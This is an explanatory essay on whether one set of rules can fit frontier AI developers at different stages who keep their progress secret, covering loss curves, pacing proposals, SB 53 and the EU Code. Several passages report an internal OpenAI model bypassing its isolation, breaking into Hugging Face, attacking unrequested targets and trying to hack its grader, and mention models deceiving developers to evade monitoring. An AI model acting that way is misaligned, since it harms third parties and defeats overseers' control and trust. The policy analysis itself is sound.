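# Can one set of rules fit all AI developers when each is at a different stage and conceals its position?

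## Developers, models and three meanings of a single rule

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) compete with them, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. These companies differ in what their models can do and in how well they can test and control them, and each keeps much of this secret from its rivals. Governments, and lately the companies themselves, have begun to discuss rules for the whole group. It is unclear whether one set of rules could work when the companies are at different stages and outsiders cannot easily tell which stage each has reached.

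### How a developer makes a model

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the result a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other AI techniques mainly use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

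The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate for pretraining multiplies the parameters in use by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the common reference point of 10^26. Outsiders can misjudge a model's training compute badly. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder,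 Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 operations.

Compute describes what a developer put in. Pretraining loss describes what came out: how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that in fact came next at position i, then over a text of N tokens

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

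and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter the loss would be 1.39 and the perplexity 4. Lower is better on both scales, and OpenAI works with the logarithm of perplexity, which is simply the loss, as the German site KIberblick explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

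More compute generally lowers a model's loss and improves its performance on tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that, when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks.

Reinforcement learning breaks this relation because it can raise a model's capability without changing its pretraining loss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded more broadly from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023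 and late 2025 came after pretraining. The research group Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it dates a speed-up to the months when developers turned to heavier reinforcement learning, but developers were also giving models more computing power to answer each question and having them reason in text first. Either way, a regulator who knew a developer's training compute and pretraining loss would still not know what its models could do.

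### Internal models, readiness and safety frameworks

The regulator would not learn it from the products on sale either. An internal model is one that a developer has trained, and may use in its own work, but has not released. Anthropic's recent figures include three of them, dated August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, as Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR. Some of these models are unfinished, while others are held back on purpose. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described both Anthropic and OpenAI as having deliberately held models back by August.

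A model used only inside a company can still do damage. In July 2026 the public learned that one of OpenAI's internal models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

That incident shows why capability and readiness need separate names. Capability is what a developer's models can do, including the models it has not released. Readiness is how well the developer can test, monitor, secure and control them. OpenAI's model was capable enough to attack another company, and OpenAI was not ready enough to contain it. Capability and readiness may not advance together. A company a year behind in capability may be two years behind in monitoring, and its weaker model could then be less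 safe to train than the leader's.

Most of what outsiders know about readiness comes from safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the large developers founded, gives a typical example. A developer names in advance a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background make and use biological or chemical weapons. It might then ask novices to carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The result informs decisions about further development or release. Each company writes its own framework, so two companies can both follow theirs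 fully and still hold themselves to quite different standards.

### Common limit, common formula, common procedure

People who call for a single set of rules for all these companies may have very different rules in mind. Suppose there are two developers, Northern and Southern. Northern leads. It owns a million AI chips, and its best model has a loss of 0.80 on an agreed test text. Southern owns 300,000 chips, and its best model has a loss of 0.90 on the same text. Both lower their loss by 0.10 a year, so Southern is a year behind.

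**A common limit** sets the same ceiling or requirement for every developer covered. Suppose that no developer may train a model with a loss below 0.80. Northern has to stop improving its pretraining at once, while Southern can continue for a year, until it catches up. The rule does not ensure that Southern's monitoring will be as good as Northern's by then.

A limit can also be a freeze, which has the opposite effect on Southern. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. They suggest the government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside users. If that requirement covered both developers, neither would advance and Southern would stay a year behind.

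Pachocki's proposal, which he calls "common limits", is closer to the ceiling. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the passage, in which developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. If "our" refers to the industry, a breakthrough at Northern could lift the limit for Southern as well. If each company has to reach the milestone itself, they all share the ceiling but each can pass it only when it is ready, and Southern may wait much longer.

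**A common formula** is one rule whose result depends on the developer. For example, a rule might let each developer use at most 20 per cent of its chips to train new models. Northern could then use 200,000 chips and Southern 60,000, so Northern would keep its advantage of more than three to one. Southern could not train at Northern's current scale without buying more hardware, even though its models are less capable.

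Lifland and colleagues describe a stricter version in which a company would, for example, devote at least 70 per cent of its computing power to outside users and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. They also suggest a rule based on age, under which a company could use a model to automate its own AI research only if that model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Northern would then work with its model of nine months ago. Southern's nine-month-old model would be equivalent to one that Northern had 21 months ago, so Southern would do better to rent Northern's nine-month-old model, if Northern was willing to sell access and the rule allowed it.

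**A common procedure** makes every developer follow the same steps but lets each set the content of its own safety plan. Suppose that before any large training run, a developer must write down which dangerous capabilities the new model might have, test for them, and have an outside auditor confirm that it followed its plan. Northern, whose models are close to automating AI research, has to plan for that and test for it at length. Southern can argue that its next model will fall well short of that, run a few tests to confirm this, and go ahead. A year later, Southern will face roughly the work that Northern faces now. This rule follows a developer's stage more closely than the other two invented rules, but it relies on the developer to describe that stage truthfully. Southern could also write an undemanding plan and comply with it perfectly. And if the auditor's fee is about the same for everyone,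 it takes a larger share of the smaller company's budget.

Proposals can mix these types. Lifland and colleagues consider the ideal option to be a limit on risk, for instance less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, with outside assessors judging who is under it. The limit is the same for every company, but what a company must do to stay below it depends on its models and safeguards. They concede that these judgements are subjective, which makes the scheme more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than a cap on computing power would be.

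### The difficulty in two parts

A rule that fits each developer's stage works only if someone knows that stage. To apply the 20 per cent cap, a regulator has to know how many chips Southern has and what it uses them for. Under the procedure, an auditor has to know enough about the planned model to notice that a test is missing from the plan. Even the uniform ceiling of 0.80 requires measuring every model a developer trains, including internal ones, though the regulator can write that rule without knowing any developer's stage.

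Developers also have reasons to conceal their position. Much of the relevant information is a trade secret, valuable because rivals lack it. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share such data. Tailoring rules to each developer can strengthen the incentive to conceal. A company gains by looking less advanced than it is if its duties grow with capability, and by looking better prepared than it is if permission to continue depends on readiness. If every company must file the same report, each has less to gain from distorting it, except near the threshold.

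### How the question became urgent in 2026

For years the question was largely theoretical because no leading developer wanted to slow down. That changed on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave an initial count of 1,134 signatures, and a day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200.

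The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. The statement made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, and signing it did not amount to calling for a slowdown now.

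Support was broad but uneven. An early tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* had 546 signatures from Anthropic, about 10 per cent of its staff, against 350 from OpenAI (3 per cent) and 199 from Google (2 per cent). Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki all signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. xAI was notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording was far too soft and doubted that "security measures" would contain a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how grave the danger was. Signatories didn't have to agree on a rule either, since the text is compatible with a limit, a formula or a procedure.

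On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly backed slower development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI published its internal loss curve for the first time on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December.

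## The case for common rules across all frontier developers

The endorsements of 12 September followed an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published that morning. Puel recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) that in January Amodei had already called AI an existential risk but thought it fundamentally impossible to slow down, since autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

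Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He refused to treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone. Milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them".

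### Amodei's three steps and his ladder of agreements

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company lets embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

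Pacing in this sense means that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them.

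For the international step he ranked four possible agreements from the most to the least feasible. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report, set them out:

1. Governments ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
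3. They set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. They agree to "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei defended the speed limit with a Cold War analogy, when "capping the number of missiles limited the potential for destruction" but each country kept its deterrent. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

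The higher rungs would slow a race most, but secrecy also obstructs them most because they require more knowledge of what happens inside a company. An inspector can test a model before release without knowing much about the developer's other projects. An inspector enforcing a speed limit has to see how the company uses its internal models in its own research. A limit on the overall rate of progress requires someone to measure that rate at every company.

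On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle, the speed limit, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The fifth would moderate the rate of progress across the whole industry. A pause is at the top of Amodei's ladder, but he does not recommend it, because he still considers stopping or pausing AI "both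 infeasible and undesirable".

### A federal framework, a standards body and a legal minimum

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the September essay within hours and said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, but thought that OpenAI could act without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He wrote that AI progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs", which he thought were well worth bearing.

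Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, had published his own plan in July. He saw the cyber risks of current models as an early warning of more advanced cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. He proposed a body funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). It would review frontier models before deployment and coordinate action across the industry if serious risks emerged, which could include slowing everyone down, Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). The plan is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Siegler noted that other AI leaders had endorsed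 the idea by August.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, worked out a legal version in August. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, federal law would cover any developer that has begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that addresses five kinds of risk:

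- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests for that danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results require it to respond, and when it will notify the government.

Three US states already require developers to publish frameworks, but ARI objects that these laws do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. It wants a federal minimum that the regulator revises on a fixed cycle and never lowers. Every developer would write its own plan, but each plan would have to meet this minimum. When one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum for everyone, which would spread good practice from the leader to the rest. But Northern, the leader in the earlier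 example, could then raise Southern's costs by demonstrating a safeguard that only a rich company can easily afford.

ARI adds an emergency power for dangers that the standards miss. Senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### Why one company cannot do it alone

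The argument for binding every developer starts from the fact that a model that helps someone make a pathogen does the same damage whichever company trained it. Amodei wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as Stanton quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). If Southern reaches a dangerous capability a year after Northern, the public faces the danger again. The public may have better defences by then, which would justify a laxer rule for Southern, but Southern's monitoring may also be worse than Northern's was, which would justify a stricter one. A regulator who can't tell which difference matters more has some reason to treat the two companies alike.

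A leading developer that slows down alone can delay new capabilities by no more than its lead, because its competitors keep improving. In the earlier example, Northern has a loss of 0.80 and is a year ahead of Southern. Suppose that Northern alone halves its rate of improvement, from 0.10 to 0.05 a year. Southern catches up after two years, when both reach 0.70, and leads from then on. The world then gets each new level of capability one year later than it otherwise would have, and Northern could not extend that delay by slowing down further.

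If a rule slows both companies to 0.05 a year, Northern stays 0.10 ahead. In this sense, a common rule removes the penalty for caution. The delay also keeps growing. The first model with a loss of 0.60 appears after four years, compared with three if only Northern slows and two if nobody does. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whoever is ahead benefits most, since at half speed Southern needs two years rather than one to reach Northern's present position.

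Anthropic's own conduct fits the argument. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project models such delays, estimates that 14 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, and 60 to 90 days by about two months. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic also postponed its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. These concessions are real but small. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that their proposals would otherwise look like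 "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reported.

A rule removes the penalty for slowing down only against the rivals it binds. American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. The countries face the same calculation as the companies Northern and Southern. To protect the lead, he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and guard model weights and research secrets against theft.

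Identical rules also have practical advantages. Inspectors who run the same test at every company can compare the results and learn from one inspection what to look for in the next. If the rules contain no special terms, a company that wants an exception has to ask for it openly, and its rivals will notice. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria that it has not specified, and a published standard would at least give companies something to contest. These advantages are clearest for a common limit. Under ARI's own plan, every developer writes a different framework, so examiners must check whether the company follows its framework and also judge whether the framework meets the federal minimum. That judgment leaves room for argument, and a company with good lawyers may use it to win concessions that it could not get as a formal exception.

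### One text for developers at different stages

Supporters of common rules propose a capability trigger, so that a duty begins only when a model can do a specified thing. This is their answer to the objection that a single rule would either burden Southern for no purpose or fail to constrain Northern. ARI's frameworks would work this way, with thresholds that developers express as model behaviour or test results. Amodei's waiting period would too, since it applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities.

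Suppose the law requires strict isolation and outside monitoring for any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Northern's next model can do this, so Northern has to build the safeguards now, but Southern's cannot, so Southern has no new obligations. A year later Southern's model can do it too, and Southern must build the same safeguards, even if its security staff are two years behind Northern's. The law applies to both companies without being amended and without anyone having to classify them as leaders or laggards.

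OpenAI did something similar in September, when it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards and meet a critical cybersecurity threshold, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). It could do this without knowing how far its rivals had got, but OpenAI both set the threshold and applied it to itself.

A trigger also reduces what the regulator has to know. A tailored rule might require a full picture of how advanced Southern is, while a trigger requires only knowing whether a given model has crossed a threshold. The regulator can determine that correctly without Southern revealing its training methods.

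But somebody has to give that answer, and they can get it wrong in several ways. One is to leave some companies outside the law altogether. Only the largest training runs today reach ARI's compute threshold, but more efficient methods may eventually let a developer match current frontier models without any run above it, and that developer would escape the law. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

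For the developers that the law covers, the trigger depends on tests, and a company that tests half-heartedly will find less. ARI would therefore have federal teams test the models themselves and have examiners look for evaluations that the company should have run but did not. It would also apply the same duties to internal models. These measures address neglect and some kinds of concealment, but they don't settle what to do when competent people disagree about the same results. Lifland thinks such contested judgement calls are almost impossible to avoid in the present state of risk assessment, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies' own judgement of the risks even less. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that regulation will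 have less force without scientifically valid ways to test models.

Timing is a further weakness. A test can show that a finished model has crossed the threshold, but by then someone can steal the model or it can escape its isolation, as OpenAI's internal model did in July. Amodei proposes requiring a risk assessment at the start of training, which means forecasting what the model will be able to do. Forecasts get harder as progress speeds up, and a company could pass the threshold between two inspections. 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that when a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether outside evaluators could keep up, he replied that they could tell the companies what pace they could handle, and that this might help to set the limit. On that view, the threshold works only if something else keeps progress slow enough for evaluators to notice when a company crosses it.

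### Where supporters of common rules disagree

Altman would start with voluntary action, as Amodei has, but Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". ARI wants a statute that expires after nine years unless Congress renews it. Amodei and ARI would both let states impose stricter rules than the federal ones. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, so a careless company could still be sued even if it complied with the law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Such a federal minimum would treat developers alike within each state, but their duties could still differ between California and Texas.

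There is a deeper dispute over which countries the rules should cover. Hassabis and ARI begin with the United States, and Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a meaningful slowdown would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

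They also disagree about who should write the standard. In his CBS interview, Amodei described companies working out release standards together, with the government present. Hassabis would have an industry-funded body do the testing. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubt that the industry should police itself at all. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and would consult them, but insists that "input is different from authorship" and would leave the final text to the regulator alone.

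## The case for duties that vary with the developer

ARI's plan assumes that a regulator can learn enough about frontier AI to write a good standard for it. Where that is doubtful, a government can make the companies write some of the rules. One statute then covers every company, but its requirements vary by company, either because each writes some of its own obligations or because the statute contains a formula.

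### Requiring firms to plan

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when governments should rely on firms' own planning. A government can tell a firm how to act, for instance by requiring a particular filter on a chimney. It can set a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and let the firm choose how to meet it. Or it can step in earlier, through what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation, and require managers to study their own hazards, decide what to do about them, and keep records that an inspector can read.

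In food safety, one legal requirement can lead to different duties for different companies. American meat plants must identify the points at which contamination could enter, set a limit for each, and record whether they kept to it. A plant that cooks chicken and a plant that grinds raw beef must both meet this requirement, but the first plant's plan may depend on cooking temperature and the second's on refrigeration.

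Coglianese and Lazer thought required planning worked best when firms differ widely and the government finds it hard to measure the results it wants. If firms are similar, the government can prescribe the best method for all of them. If results are easy to measure, it can set a target and let each firm reach it in its own way. Required planning is useful when neither is possible, because it draws on what a firm knows about its own operations that the regulator doesn't.

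Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Developers differ in capability and readiness, and a regulator can't measure the result that matters most, the absence of a catastrophe, because a company that has never caused one may just have been lucky. Coglianese and Colton Crum applied the argument to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for guardrails, which are fixed barriers beside a known road. A leash lets a dog wander but protects passers-by only if someone keeps hold of it. Coglianese and Crum would likewise let developers choose how to manage risk and have people oversee how well they do it.

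Some evidence from other industries suggests that required planning works. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American manufacturing plants and found that those required to plan how to prevent pollution cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. She could establish this because plants report their releases each year, but nobody has a comparable figure for catastrophic AI risk. One reason to require planning for AI is that results are hard to measure, but this also makes it hard to tell whether the planning is working.

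### What SB 53 asks of each tier

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is close to this model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group. SB 53 was intended to implement the group's recommendations. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

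The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and first set it at $100 million, according to another California Assembly analysis.

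Every frontier developer has three main duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. And it must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

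A large frontier developer must also "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company:

- decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- reduces the risks it finds
- uses outside assessors
- protects the weights of unreleased models against theft
- manages the risks of using models internally

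The law requires the company to describe its approach to each topic but does not prescribe the approach. Once the company has published its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose Northern promises in its framework to cut off internet access for any model that can do a week of a researcher's work, while Southern promises to repeat all its safety tests whenever it quadruples its training compute. If both companies quadruple their compute and skip a round of tests, only Southern has broken the law, because only Southern promised to repeat them.

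The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The revenue test only roughly separates these companies from those at the frontier, because revenue measures neither capability nor readiness. A startup with rich investors could train a leading model before it had sold anything and would not have to produce a framework, while a large company well behind the frontier would have to produce a complete one if it had trained a single model above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, which gives the legislature a chance to correct them.

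### New York, Illinois and the European Code

New York and Illinois have since copied the design. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three states use the same core template, with the same tiers and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. The firm considers the template a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

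The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, also asks developers to write their own frameworks. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs has a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
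| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 for the underlying duties |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

The Code prescribes more of a framework's content than the state laws do. Every signatory whose models fall under its safety chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and estimate when it will pass the highest level it has reached so far. The Code therefore makes each developer place itself on a scale that the developer designs.

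The Code adjusts its requirements to the developer in two other ways. Smaller companies may comply by simpler means, and any developer may do less testing if its new model is no more dangerous than a reference model that has already gone through the full process. Southern would lose most of the benefit of the second concession because of secrecy, even though its next model will resemble the one that Northern released a year ago. A developer that relies on a reference model must know a good deal about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and companies seldom know that much about a rival's model, so in practice Southern could compare its new model only with its own older ones.

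### Weak plans and plans that nobody can compare

A company that writes its own obligations has a reason to write easy ones. SB 53 strengthens that incentive because the state can penalise a company for breaking a demanding promise but not for omitting it. A company can also weaken its framework later without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

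Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, spoke at the launch of a new California bill eleven months after SB 53 took effect. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes him as saying that basic safety practices could reduce the danger, but "companies largely are not doing them" because they are unwilling to risk falling behind. Adler was there to argue for stricter law, but his explanation is plausible, since a company that must keep up with its rivals will not voluntarily take on burdens that they avoid.

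SB 53 also requires companies to report fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had no reported casualties. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could dispute each of these conditions at length.

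Even honest and ambitious plans may be impossible to compare. Suppose Northern reports that novices completed 40 per cent of the steps towards making a pathogen with its model's help, and 25 per cent without it. Southern reports that its model answered 70 per cent of the questions in a virology exam. Both have described how they assess biological risk, as the law requires, but nobody can tell from these figures which model is more dangerous. That undermines the case for tailoring duties, because a regulator who can't compare the models can't judge whether Southern's weaker safeguards are adequate for its model.

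Supporters of required planning reply that the law can set a minimum and leave the rest to the company. SB 53 sets the topics a plan must cover, and the EU Code also sets some of the risks it must address. A legislature could go further and require every developer to run one shared test for each danger alongside its own tests. Northern and Southern would then both have results from at least one shared biological test, and each could still choose its own safeguards.

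California is already considering a stricter minimum. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 as a revision of SB 53. In *RTFB*, a close reading of two California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and lower the compute threshold. He thinks California should have passed something more like this in 2025.

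Requiring minimum content makes companies' frameworks easier to compare but does less to strengthen weak ones. A shared test gives comparable numbers, but somebody must still decide whether a company's response to its result is good enough. Coglianese and Lazer warned that regulators would have to intervene at several stages of a firm's work and that people disagree about what good management is. The Illinois audit solves only part of this problem, because confirming that a company followed an undemanding plan does not improve the plan. The more content the law fixes, the more the frameworks will resemble each other, until the scheme differs little from the common rules that ARI wants.

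### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 applies to a company because of a model it has trained. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying the law based on characteristics of the company itself, perhaps its total annual spending on AI research and development. American law often works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

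Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It came out in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI released it with a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, because the bill identified dangerous models by the compute used to train them. A law triggered by OpenAI's spending would have covered the company and every model it made.

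Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties themselves to cover the company's activities as a whole. A regulator could ask how the company protects secret algorithms that would help a rival or a foreign government, or whether an employee could sabotage its critical safety systems. The regulator couldn't answer these questions by testing a finished model. This is an advantage for rules about readiness, because monitoring and security depend more on a company and its staff than on any single model. A regulator that deals with Southern continuously would also be more likely to notice that its security has fallen behind its models.

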